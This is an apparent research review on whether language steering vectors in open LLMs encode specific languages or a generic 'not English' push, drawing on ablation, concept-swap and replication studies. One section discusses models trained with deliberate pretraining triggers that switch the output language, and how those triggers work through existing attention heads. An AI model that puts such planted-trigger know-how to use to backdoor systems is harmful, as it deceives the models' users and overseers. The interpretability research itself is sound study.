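As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering a prompt in English, 6% in Spanish, 3% in German and 1% in Swahili. A purely generic vector adds 5 to the score of every non-English language and leaves the English score unchanged. Models exponentiate scores to get probabilities, so this multiplies the weight of each non-English language by e⁵ (about 148).

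| Language | Chance before steering | Weight after the push | Chance after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0.90 | 6% |
| Spanish | 6% | 8.90 | 57% |
| German | 3% | 4.45 | 28% |
| Swahili | 1% | 1.48 | 9% |

The vector boosts Swahili and Spanish equally, so Spanish remains six times as likely as Swahili. A stronger push doesn't change that ratio. With e¹⁰ instead of e⁵, English almost disappears and the other three languages approach 60%, 30% and 10%.

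For Swahili to become more likely than Spanish, the vector has to add more than ln 6 ≈ 1.8 to the log-odds of Swahili against Spanish (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). It has to add about 2.5 to reach a success rate of 57%, which a vector labelled "Spanish" reaches with nothing specific to Spanish in it.

Strength does matter for a vector that is only partly generic. Suppose that at strength 1 a Swahili vector adds 5 to the score of every foreign language and a further 0.5 to Swahili. Spanish is then the most likely output at strengths from about 0.5 to 3.6, and Swahili above that. Testing only strength 1 would show a collapse into Spanish, even though the vector contains information about Swahili. The text may or may not still be coherent at strength 4.

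Wong and colleagues' results suggest how large the specific part can be. In 100 translations, their unsteered Gemma 3 4B wrote Spanish 44 times and Indonesian once, yet their Indonesian vector succeeded on 89% of the same sentences. Even if every miss was in Spanish, the vector raised the odds of Indonesian over Spanish by a factor of about 356, or 5.9 in log-odds. A single Indonesian output is an unreliable baseline, but the shift is well above anything a generic push could produce.

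### Where the starting odds come from

A language's starting odds differ from its share of the training text. A model whose corpus is 2% Swahili doesn't answer 2% of English questions in Swahili. The prompt also has a large effect, even within one model. Gemma 3 1B often used German for short sentences when the prompt left the language open, but never did on another dataset.

Fine-tuning also affects which language a model uses. *CC-Tuning* (2025) compares several ways of fine-tuning a model on multilingual instructions. One of them, SDRRL, transfers knowledge from well-resourced languages to poorly resourced ones, so its training examples often have a question in one language and an answer in another. Models trained with SDRRL often switched away from the prompt's language, while the other methods caused no significant problem with switching. This difference can't be explained by each language's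 share of the pretraining corpus, because fine-tuning doesn't change that corpus.

The way a model picks each token can turn a slight preference for one language into a certain switch. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examines the points where Qwen3-8B could sample a token from the wrong language. A wrong-language token ranked first at 57% of these points, but a token in the right language was among the top three at 99% of them. Greedy decoding always takes the top-ranked token, so the model would switch languages at all of the 57%. The model then continues from text that includes the first foreign word, which makes more of the same language likely.

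In the toy example, greedy decoding could therefore produce Spanish every time on that prompt, even though sampling would produce it only 57% of the time. The success rate of steering depends on the decoding method as well as the vector.

### Five explanations for a wrong language

Suppose that a vector for Kazakh fails, and the model writes something else. Kazakh is a Turkic language, and in Kazakhstan people mostly write it in Cyrillic letters. If the prompt is in German, and the model saw more Spanish than any other foreign language in training, each explanation predicts a different output:

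| Explanation | Output when the Kazakh vector fails on a German prompt |
|---|---|
| The foreign language with the most training text wins | Spanish |
| The model defaults to English | English |
| A close relative takes over | Turkish |
| Another language in the same script takes over | Russian |
| The model stays in the prompt's language | German |

Most experiments use language combinations that can't separate these explanations. If the prompt is in English, a model produces English whether it stays in the prompt's language or defaults to English. A Catalan vector that produces Spanish fits three rows, because Spanish is related to Catalan, shares its script and has far more text. Some observations fit no row well. For example, Tiny Aya once switched from Thai to Vietnamese, though Cohere Labs could not reproduce the switch. The two languages are unrelated and use different scripts, and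 Vietnamese is unlikely to be the model's best-represented foreign language.

The explanations can also combine. Suppose that in the toy model Spanish starts at 6%, Portuguese at 2% and Galician at 0.1%. A vector for Galician adds b to the log-odds of Galician and, because the languages are similar, 0.8b to Portuguese (its closest major relative) and 0.6b to Spanish. It also gives a generic push that removes English. The most likely output is Spanish when b is below about 5.5, Portuguese when it is between 5.5 and 15, and Galician only above 15. Neither training share nor kinship alone would explain this sequence.

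### What language-confusion scores leave out

Models also produce the wrong language without any steering, and those errors could show which language they fall back on. Researchers now call such errors *language confusion*. *OLA* (2026) traces the topic to machine translation, where researchers have studied "off-target" translations since at least 2020. It also cites Marchisio and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that language models sometimes ignore an explicit instruction such as "Respond in Hindi", or answer a Hindi question in another language. The switch can affect a whole response, a sentence or a single word.

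*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) applies the two settings of Marchisio and colleagues' Language Confusion Benchmark to 15 languages. In the monolingual setting, the model is expected to answer in the language of the prompt. In the cross-lingual setting, an English prompt asks for an answer in another language. If the model answers in English there, it may be defaulting to English or staying in the prompt's language. Errors in the monolingual setting are better evidence of fallback, because a model that answers a Thai prompt in English can't be staying in the prompt's language.

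The usual scores count wrong-language errors without recording which language the model used instead. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* gives defaulting to English as its example of language confusion, but its measure is the proportion of responses in which every line is in the requested language. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) measures errors by token, line and whole response. Its token score identifies languages by their Unicode characters, a method that can't distinguish English from Spanish, German or Swahili. For lines and responses it uses fastText but, like the steering studies, records only whether the language was the intended one.

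Scoring rules can hide a model's fallback to English. *TLPO* (2026) tests a training method for reducing language confusion in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese under two rules. One treats English as neutral, and the other counts any unrequested English as confusion. The lenient rule is often sensible, since Korean and Japanese writers use many English names and technical terms. But under that rule, a model that always fell back on English would appear to have no fallback language.

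The missing information is a count of how often the model produces each language when it is prompted, rather than steered, to use a particular one. If the wrong-language outputs for Kazakh, Swahili and Thai were mostly in the same language other than English, they would support the fallback claim without any steering. If they were mostly in English, anyone arguing that the vector is generic would still have to explain why steering produced Spanish instead.

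### Vectors that were not meant to change the language

A steering vector for informality or mathematical reasoning is not intended to push a model towards any particular language. If the model switches languages when steered with such a vector, the language it switches to might be its default, provided that the vector has no hidden language bias.

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, steered the formality of text written by Gemma-2-9B-IT. They compared slang and literal uses of the same words, such as "fire", in English, Hebrew and Russian, and found ten SAE features at layer 20 that responded to slang in all three. They averaged these features' directions into one vector and used it to steer the model's completions of 20 unfinished sentences in each of nine languages. Six of the languages, including Thai, Georgian and Amharic, were not used to choose the features.

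About 90% of roughly 1,080 completions stayed in the language of the prompt. The rate was above 95% for Hebrew, Russian and Japanese, and above 80% for the other languages. Apart from isolated cases, the remaining completions switched to English. English isn't the language of an Amharic or Georgian prompt, isn't related to it and doesn't share its script, so of the five explanations, only a default to English fits well.

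But the vector itself may have contributed. Kialy and colleagues found that the features make many English words more likely, such as "dudes" and "vibes". One feature outside the core set of ten distinguished slang from literal uses in Hebrew and Russian but not in English, yet it promoted the English words "stuff", "crazy" and "gonna". So pushing the model towards informality could also push it towards English vocabulary.

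The pattern of switches supports this. The model stayed in the prompt's language most reliably when steered towards formality, even though those tests used strengths of up to 150, compared with 100 for informality. If any large enough disturbance made the model default to English, we would expect the strongest steering to cause the most switches. Kialy and colleagues also steered with random features, but they used that control to check formality in English and German. Checking the output language for Thai or Amharic prompts under the same random vectors would show how much of the switching comes from this direction.

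Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had more reason to worry about language switches in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*. They took problems that a model solved in English or Spanish but failed in, say, Korean. They looked for features that were the strongest at some point in the successful answers but never in the failed ones, discarded the most common half, and boosted some of the rest while the model worked in Korean. The size of each boost was the feature's average activation in the successful language minus its average in Korean, so the vector they added could easily have included some of the direction for English or Spanish.

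Song and colleagues' method mostly didn't change the output language. They used GlotLID, a language identifier, to check 40 combinations of model, benchmark, source language and target language. In 37 of them, the share of text segments in the target language moved by less than 1.5 percentage points. Discarding the most common features probably helped prevent a change, because a feature that marks Spanish would be active in most Spanish answers. Of 28 features selected for the English–Korean pair, only three responded exclusively to English words ("of", "the" and "to").

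The three exceptions all used Spanish as the source. In Qwen2.5-7B, the target-language share rose slightly for Swahili. In Gemma-2-9B, it fell on 311 mathematics problems, from 97.6% to 93.1% of segments for Thai and from 99.0% to 89.7% for Vietnamese. The number of whole responses counted as errors rose from about two to 13 for Thai and from one to ten for Vietnamese. The same model showed no drop on these problems when the source was English.

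If these few responses contain Spanish, the vector carried over its source language, whereas English would mean the model defaulted to a language the vector didn't come from. Song and colleagues publish the share of text in the target language, but not what language the rest is in.

Their unsteered results also weaken the idea that knowing a language poorly is enough to make a model switch to another. On 250 school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 80% of the Thai versions and only 15% of the Swahili ones. Yet it answered 99.6% of the Swahili problems in Swahili and only 63.6% of the Thai problems in Thai. The low Thai figure is probably not due to the language identifier struggling with answers full of numbers, because it labelled all of Gemma's responses to the Thai problems as Thai. Qwen apparently often solved the Thai problems in some other language.

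### When the push is too large for the language

The size of a vector can also cause wrong or broken output. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of sentiment vector in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One is built from English word lists and the other from word lists in 11 languages, including Hausa, Javanese and Sundanese. Each vector is the average activation for positive words minus the average for negative words.

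They explain that English vectors are long, while representations of low-resource languages occupy a smaller region of activation space. A push that is moderate for English can therefore overwhelm Javanese, an effect they call "linguistic collapse". The term refers to a mismatch of scale, not a mislabelled language vector. English words appear on both sides of the subtraction, so the generic component and anything specific to English should largely cancel.

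Pooling the word lists reduces the mismatch, possibly because the pooled vector is shorter. It is roughly the average of 11 vectors, one per language. If they all had length 1 and were perpendicular, their average would have length 1/√11, or about 0.30. If each pair had a cosine of 0.5, it would have length 0.74. A shorter vector can do less damage even if its direction is no better. Scaling the English vector down to the same length would separate the effect of length from that of direction.

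The same problem affects language directions. A vector that is long relative to the activations it modifies can disrupt the text before its specific part has any useful effect. If a Swahili vector produced Swahili at a low strength, Spanish at a higher one and nonsense at a still higher one, its label would be correct but the higher strengths would be too strong. Giving all vectors the same length doesn't make them equally strong relative to the activations in each language.

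### Spanish as a starting position

Sentences that are correct in two languages offer another way to look for a default. *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week") is both Portuguese and Spanish. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* uses about 70 such sentences to see which language Llama 3.2 1B places them closer to. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over a sentence's tokens, then measured how far the result was from the average for each of three languages, Portuguese, Spanish and French, computed on sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings.

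The paper concludes that the model leans towards Spanish, with ambiguous sentences starting closer to Portuguese and moving towards Spanish from layer 4 onwards. The figures for three of the 16 layers support the movement more clearly than the conclusion:

| Layer | Closest to Portuguese | Closest to Spanish | Closest to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 8 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 32% | 68% |

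The share of sentences closest to Spanish does rise, but most are still closest to Portuguese halfway through the model, and most end up closest to French, although none of them could be French. Even among the sentences with a clearly Portuguese introduction, 97% are closest to French at the last layer. Something besides language must be affecting these distances, perhaps the difference between news sentences and parliamentary speeches.

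The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers put an introductory sentence in Portuguese or Spanish before each ambiguous sentence and measured how far the representation of the ambiguous part moved. Portuguese introductions moved it further, and the movement was more concentrated in the dimensions that best distinguish the three languages. This would be expected if the representation started out nearer to Spanish. But a more informative introduction would have the same effect, and in the paper's printed example the Portuguese introduction is longer than the Spanish one (five words versus three).

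If the lean is real, it resembles the head start in the toy calculation. But the lean is in how the model represents text it reads, and the model wrote nothing in the experiment. Having the model continue the ambiguous sentences and counting the languages it uses would test the connection directly.

The paper also describes a classifier trained on the model's activations for about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences each. Its F-scores, where 1 means no missed sentences and no wrong labels, were 0.93 to 0.97 for Portuguese and Spanish, depending on the layer, and 0.84 to 0.89 for their smaller relatives Galician and Asturian. The model therefore holds a good deal of information about Galician and Asturian, even though they are harder to identify. The scores don't show whether the classifier mistook Galician sentences for Portuguese, as the close relationship between the two languages would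 suggest, or for Spanish.

Hindi has official support in Llama, much more than Galician does, yet it scored only 0.74 to 0.77. The classifier confused it with other languages written in Devanagari, so the errors followed script. A model writing Hindi might make different errors from the classifier's.

### Models trained on different mixtures

All the models above came with fixed training data, so these experiments can't show that changing a language's share of the data would change the fallback language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* comes closest because it uses models trained for the study. Four had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their training text, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A fifth model was trained on equal amounts of those four languages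 and no English. All five used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of text in the five languages, which removes one common advantage of English.

To see how these models choose a language, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, which split the feed-forward layers' work into sparse features and show how features in one layer affect those in later layers. A few features in the last layers were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. They were mostly inactive at the start of a text, where the language is still unclear, especially among English, French and German. An initial advantage for one language would also matter most there.

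The language-substitution experiment tests whether these features control the output. The researchers set one language's late features to zero and added those of another, using activations copied from a translation of the prompt. The correct word in the new language then ranked substantially higher, although getting it to first place usually required further changes or a search for the right strength. The late features therefore carry usable information about specific languages. But the researchers chose the replacement language, so the experiment can't show which language the model would fall back on.

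Dominant languages had fewer of these very active features, both in the researchers' own models and in Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers suggest that English is a default output that needs less explicit marking. If so, a model would produce Spanish only if something actively signaled "foreign", and it would produce English if its foreign-language features were too weak. That would fit the switches to English in the formality experiment.

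Arabic's low share of the training text also made one answer worse without changing its language, although the fallback claim might have suggested a switch to English or French. When asked to complete "The opposite of 'men' is" in Arabic, the model trained on 90% English lacked a group of features that linked men and women, and a competing copying mechanism favoured the word for "men" from the prompt. Adding the missing features restored the correct Arabic answer.

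The paper's overlap figures of 89% among non-English languages and 77% with English are inconsistent with its own definition, so they are weak evidence for a "foreign" category, or for anything else, until someone explains how they were calculated. By that definition, a feature belongs to a language if at least half of the text sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can belong to both French and German only if the split is exactly half and half, so the overlaps should be close to zero. The calculation must have differed from the stated definition.

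Even at face value, these results don't suggest that training share is the cause. The gap between the two kinds of overlap was about 12 points in the model with 20% of each language, and it almost vanished in the model with 90% English. If the dominance of English created it, the category should have been more distinct in the second model. The gap in the balanced model might come from the data, since the English text presumably came from OpenWebText and the rest from FineWeb2, which differ in sources and filtering.

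The mixtures also cannot directly test the fallback claim, because the non-English languages always have equal shares. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on 30% Spanish and 10% German, and the other on 10% Spanish and 30% German. If training share determines the fallback language, a generic vector's errors should be in Spanish for the first model and in German for the second. The existing models, which the researchers have released, could already provide half of this test. When German, French, Arabic and Chinese have equal shares, training share predicts no favourite among them. If generic vectors still kept producing French, the cause would have to be something else, such as its resemblance to English.

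## Removing or swapping a language representation

Steering shows how a model responds when researchers add a vector to its activations, but not whether the model relies on that direction when it reads or writes Spanish without interference. To test that, researchers remove the direction during an ordinary task, or replace it with another, and see what errors result. Removing a Spanish-specific direction should impair the model's Spanish and little else, while removing a generic "not English" direction should impair many foreign languages at once.

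### What removal should damage

Directional ablation takes out the part of an activation that lies along a direction:

h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

Here v̂ is the language direction v scaled to length 1. Later layers then can't read anything along v unless another layer writes to that direction again.

The toy model roughly predicts the effect of ablating the English-contrast direction v_es = g + s_es − s_en. If the constant c is perpendicular to v_es, ablation shifts each language's average in proportion to that average's dot product with v_es. The dot product is γ² + s² for Spanish, γ² for any other foreign language and −s² for English. The table gives the size of each shift relative to Spanish.

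| Length of g | Spanish | French, Japanese or Swahili | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2s | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If g, the component shared by non-English languages, is large, ablating the "Spanish" direction moves Japanese representations nearly as far as Spanish ones. Without g, ablating the direction leaves Japanese representations unchanged but moves English ones as far as Spanish ones, because the direction includes −s_en, the English-specific component with its sign reversed.

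An ablation study that measures only Spanish and English could therefore mistake each vector for the other. The mostly generic vector would seem to affect only Spanish, and the vector with no generic component would seem to damage both languages. Researchers need to measure a third language to tell the two vectors apart. Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues included other languages in their ablations and found that the damage was mostly to the intended language, although both groups removed features they had selected for being language-specific.

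Activations can also shift without damaging the model's performance. The model may hold the same information along other directions, so a harmless ablation doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the removed direction. Conversely, almost any disturbance may hurt performance in a language the model has barely learned. Removing a random direction of comparable strength would show how much of the damage comes from disturbance in general.

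### One French feature in Gemma 3

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) reports that suppressing a single French-specific SAE feature in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, reduced the models' production of French but left their comprehension of it intact. Their general reasoning, measured with the multiple-choice exam MMLU, also remained intact.

This measurement is finer than those in the earlier ablations. Deng et al. and Wong et al. measured how well a model predicts the next word of a French text, which requires both understanding the text so far and predicting that it will continue in French. A model could do worse because it no longer understands the text, or only because it now predicts words in another language. The Gemma 3 result suggests that one feature can affect which language the model predicts without affecting its understanding of the text.

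The suppression result is weaker evidence that the feature is specific to French. Suppressing a feature that promoted output in any foreign language would also reduce French production, could leave French comprehension intact, and would have little effect on MMLU, whose standard version is in English. The abstract calls the feature French-specific but gives no results for Spanish, German or Japanese output while the feature is suppressed. Those results would show whether the feature promotes French or any language other than English. Results for both Spanish and Italian would also be needed to rule out a feature for Romance languages.

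The text a model produces in place of French when the feature is suppressed would also be informative. If the model is asked for French and writes English, suppression has returned it to its default. If it writes Spanish, suppression has changed only which non-English language it uses, which would be good evidence that the model represents "not English" separately from the choice of a specific language.

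The paper concludes more broadly that such interventions change which outputs a model tends to produce but leave its knowledge intact. The direction that controls whether a model outputs French may therefore differ from the directions it uses to process French input, and a probe trained on French text could pick up either.

### A direction for every word

The most detailed replacement experiment uses directions derived from words instead of example texts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

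Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. They construct the lens in three steps:

1. Pick a layer and a token position. Calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream there would change the final layer's residual stream, at that position and at every later one.
2. Average the result over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. This gives one matrix J for the layer.
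3. For each token y in the vocabulary, combine J with the token's output vector u(y) to get the direction v_y = Jᵀu(y).

To a first approximation, moving the residual stream along v_y makes the model more likely to say y, immediately or later in the text. The averaging matters because a change might lead to the word "Spanish" in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. Replacing J with the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, reduces the method to the logit lens.

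To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues take the part of h that lies in the plane of their two directions and write it as a sum, c_S v_Spanish + c_F v_French. They exchange the two coefficients and leave the rest of h alone. A little algebra shows what this adds to the activation:

h′ − h = (c_S − c_F)(v_French − v_Spanish)

If the coefficients are 5 for Spanish and 1 for French, for example, the swap adds four times the difference between the French and Spanish directions. Anything the two directions share cancels, just as g does in a peer contrast. A swap between two foreign languages can therefore show whether the model distinguishes them, but not whether it also has a generic "foreign" signal. The swap also does very little if the two coefficients are similar.

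An experiment in the training-mixture study also replaced one language with another, but it used features from the last layers, and its goal was to change the model's next word. Gurnee and colleagues instead asked which tasks depend on the representation they swapped.

### Spanish for French, on four kinds of task

They gave the model short prose passages whose language was obvious but never stated. With each passage, they asked the model to name the language, to answer a question that depends on it, to continue the passage, or to say whether the passage switches language partway through. They swapped the directions at the tokens of the question. In the worked example, the passage is in Spanish and the swap exchanges "Spanish" with "French":

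| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

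Across eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of task matched the swapped-in language on essentially every trial. The swap hardly changed the continuations or the detection of a foreign sentence.

The swaps are good evidence that the directions are language-specific in one sense, because a generic "not English" direction couldn't turn "Spanish" into "French" or "Hola" into "Bonjour". But the same directions appear to have almost no role when the model simply continues writing Spanish. Someone who verified a "Spanish direction" by asking the model which language it was reading could therefore be right about the label and still find that the vector doesn't control the output.

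The swap seems to matter when the model has to work out which language is relevant before choosing an answer. This isn't exactly a distinction between reporting a language and producing it, because "Bonjour" is itself a French word. Some steering experiments also involve choosing a language first. Wong and colleagues' prompts ended in "Target language:", which encourages the model to settle on a language before writing, while Chou and colleagues had models continue ordinary English text. A vector linked to the name of a language might work much better on the first kind of prompt than on the second, but nobody appears to have tested the same vectors on both.

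The word "Spanish" appeared among the top words of the Jacobian lens at similar rates in all four kinds of task, including the two that the swap left unchanged, so detecting the signal didn't show whether the model used it. The similar rates also make it less likely that the swap failed during continuation because "Spanish" was only weakly active there, leaving little to exchange.

A parallel experiment on line lengths gave a different pattern. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the lens can miss information that a model uses for a task and show information that it doesn't use.

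### How far the language swap generalises

With only eight passages, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of change would extend to about 37% even if none of the continuations had changed. The difference between tasks is large enough to be clear despite this uncertainty, but the experiment can't show whether it is equally clear for Swahili or for closely related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese.

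Gurnee and colleagues changed the activations at the question, not at the passage, so the model may have continued in Spanish by attending to the unmodified Spanish text. It could also attend to that text when it named the language, yet it answered "French", so the two tasks do use information differently. But the result doesn't establish that the model would still continue in Spanish if the directions were swapped at every position.

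The directions also differ from those used in most of this field. The "Spanish" direction is the one that makes the model more likely to say the word "Spanish", which describes people and food as well as a language. An English-contrast vector represents the difference between Spanish and English texts and may contain much more than the name of the language.

A separate experiment suggests that a small part of a concept's representation can affect a model's answers much more than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activations on prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a part that a few word directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They next asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports or languages.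 Replacing the first part of the item's vector with another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so on 5%.

If vectors computed from Spanish text have a similar make-up, only a small part of each could allow the model to name Spanish, and the rest could serve other purposes, including writing Spanish. This is an extrapolation, since the concept vectors came from English requests about a topic, not from text in different languages.

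In another example, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". It answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in its middle layers. When the researchers swapped these English words for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The answer was still in Chinese, so whatever kept the model writing in Chinese lay at least partly outside the directions they had changed.

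They also removed many word directions at once, ablating the ten most active at each token except those for words the model was about to output. Even when they did this over a wide band of layers, the model still classified sentiment and grammatical acceptability about as well as before, but its translation quality fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This fits the idea that a model needs these directions to work towards a chosen language but not to process text in a language. But the ten directions could represent anything in the text, so translation may have worsened because the ablation removed the content of the sentences, not the language names.

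### The replications

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects invited comments published with the paper. In one of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes an independent replication of several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and a multilingual test worked both for reading concepts and for changing them. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could reflect experimenter error or a weaker model. He does not list the Spanish-for-French experiment among those he repeated.

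Nanda also expects errors in the lens to matter more for interventions than for reading. If the direction is slightly wrong, an ablation removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies the error. This is a reason to be careful with the continuation result in particular, because an imprecise swap is more likely to leave behaviour unchanged. But imprecision can't easily explain why the same swap worked so reliably on the other questions.

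In the same collection, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache say the language result agrees with their theory of conscious access, in which routine processing doesn't need the contents of a shared workspace. They discuss the original data but report no new test.

The replication that covers the language swap got a different result. *JLence*, an unreviewed code repository, reimplements the method from a written description and applies it to Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the models named, as it did in Claude, but it also changed the continuation into fluent French. In Gemma-2-9B, the repository's measure of agreement between the continuations with and without the swap fell from 100% to 24%.

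In these models, the direction for the word "French" does seem to be used in producing text. *JLence* attributes the discrepancy to scale, arguing that smaller models use such directions for everything. That is possible, but the models also differ in family and training, and the two implementations may differ in details such as which tokens they modify. Running the same code on small and large models of one family would test scale better. For now, only one study, of Claude, supports the separation between naming a language and continuing in it. The steering research in this report mostly uses models closer in size to those in *JLence*, so the separation may not apply to them.

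A control experiment in the *JLence* repository shows that a direction named after one thing can act on a wider group. Gurnee and colleagues had found that a single swap from "France" to "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. *JLence* reproduced this result, then applied the same swap to a question about Germany, which a swap specific to France should not affect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of answering "Beijing" stayed around 0.5%. In Gemma-2-9B, the answer changed from Berlin, at 58%, to Beijing, at 72%. According to the repository, the edit means "European country to China".

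Under the swap formula, the edit can affect a question about Germany only if the "France" and "China" coefficients differ there, so the "France" direction must respond to Germany too, or the "China" direction must respond to it in the opposite way. The equivalent control for languages would be to apply the Spanish-for-French swap to a German or Italian passage. If the model then said "French", the "Spanish" direction would represent a group of languages rather than Spanish alone. *JLence* doesn't report this test.

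### Shared components in models with a language switch

Researchers can also replace the activations of whole parts of a model. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the output changes. *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the GAPperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers deliberately included harmless triggers in the pretraining data. One sequence of three Latin words makes a model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

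Lasnier and colleagues first looked for the attention heads involved in writing a language without any trigger. They took 1,000 English passages, split each into a context and a continuation, and translated both into French, German, Spanish and Italian. To find French heads, for example, they gave the model an English context and measured the probability of the first token of the French continuation. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on French contexts, and counted the heads whose replacement raised that probability most as French heads.

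In the 8-billion-parameter model, any two of the four languages shared between five and eight of their top ten heads (a Jaccard index between 0.33 and 0.66). A shuffled baseline gave almost no overlap. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the model has a common set of language heads rather than a separate circuit for each language.

Shared heads aren't strong evidence for a generic "not English" signal, because an attention head can write one vector for French and a very different one for Spanish. The experiment also compares each language with English, so a head could qualify by carrying g, by carrying s_fr, or by removing something specific to English.

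Lasnier and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average on contexts in the same language as the continuation. Using the average on *Spanish* contexts instead, and measuring the probability of the *French* continuation, would help show whether the heads carry a generic signal or language-specific ones. The signal would be mostly generic if Spanish averages helped French as much as French averages do, and language-specific if they helped only Spanish.

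They then looked for the heads that respond to the triggers by comparing each real trigger with ten fake ones of the same token length. In the 8-billion-parameter model, five or six of the top ten heads for a trigger were also among the top ten for writing the corresponding language. Across all three model sizes, the overlap (Jaccard index) ranged from 0.18 to 0.66, or about three to eight shared heads. The triggers took effect early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model, while the heads that matter most for language are in the later layers. A trigger for French therefore seems to work largely through heads that the model already uses to write French.

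Patching shows that a head's activity is enough to move the output towards a language, but not that the model needs the head. Lasnier and colleagues leave ablating the heads to future work. Their four languages are all European and use the Latin alphabet, so the overlap might be smaller with Japanese or Arabic.

These models would be useful for studying fallback because at least the smallest was trained mostly on French and English, with relatively little German. If ablating some of the shared heads made the German trigger produce French, the ablation would have removed the selection of German but not the shift away from English. This result would support both halves of the collapse claim without relying on an English-contrast vector.

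### Single neurons with mixed roles

Removing individual neurons raises a different problem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces which neurons contribute to an answer in Llama 3.1 8B. A few hundred can account for a simple behaviour. For matching a verb to a singular or plural subject, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preferences almost perfectly when all the others were held at their average values.

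A model's choice between two kinds of answer can depend heavily on one neuron. In 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues multiplied the activation of a single neuron by factors between 0 and 2. In most cases, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The same technique can test whether a candidate neuron controls the language of an answer.

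Some of the neurons they describe would complicate such a test because these neurons combine language with grammar. One neuron in a late layer is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on some Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is positive at the end of English phrases that join two names with "and", and negative on plural forms in other languages, including German and Ukrainian. A neuron like the second could contribute to an English-contrast direction for several languages. However, these descriptions are based on the texts that activate each neuron most, not on a balanced comparison.

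Setting either neuron to zero would remove both an English signal and a foreign one, and might also disrupt subject-verb agreement. The quality of German text could then drop for reasons unrelated to the model's choice of German. Measuring which language the model writes separately from how well it writes it would distinguish these effects.

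## How to test whether a direction tracks one language

Anyone with an open model, a parallel corpus and a language identifier can test whether a direction tracks the language it is named after. The procedure has five steps: choose the texts, build the vector in several ways, measure activations along it, add it to activations, and remove it from them. Most of the procedure comes from published studies. The choice of languages, the comparison of contrast sets within one model and the rules for interpreting the results are proposals, and nobody appears to have run the whole sequence.

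In their work on mathematical reasoning, Song and colleagues call features *sufficient* if adding them improves the behaviour, *necessary* if suppressing them harms it, and *specific* if random features don't have the same effect. For languages, random controls are too weak a test of specificity. A vector that represents only "not English" would change the output language far more than a random vector does, so the controls have to include vectors for other foreign languages.

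### Choosing languages and texts

The languages have to separate the possible meanings of the vector. For a vector labelled "Swahili", one suitable set is:

| Role | Example | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Swahili | any signal for Swahili at all |
| Best-represented foreign language | Spanish | collapse into a fallback language |
| Close relative | Zulu | a vector for Bantu languages |
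| Unrelated language in the same script | French | a vector for Latin-script languages other than English |
| Unrelated language in another script | Japanese | a generic "not English" vector |
| Held-out languages | Turkish, Arabic, Hindi | results that depend on the languages used to build the vector |

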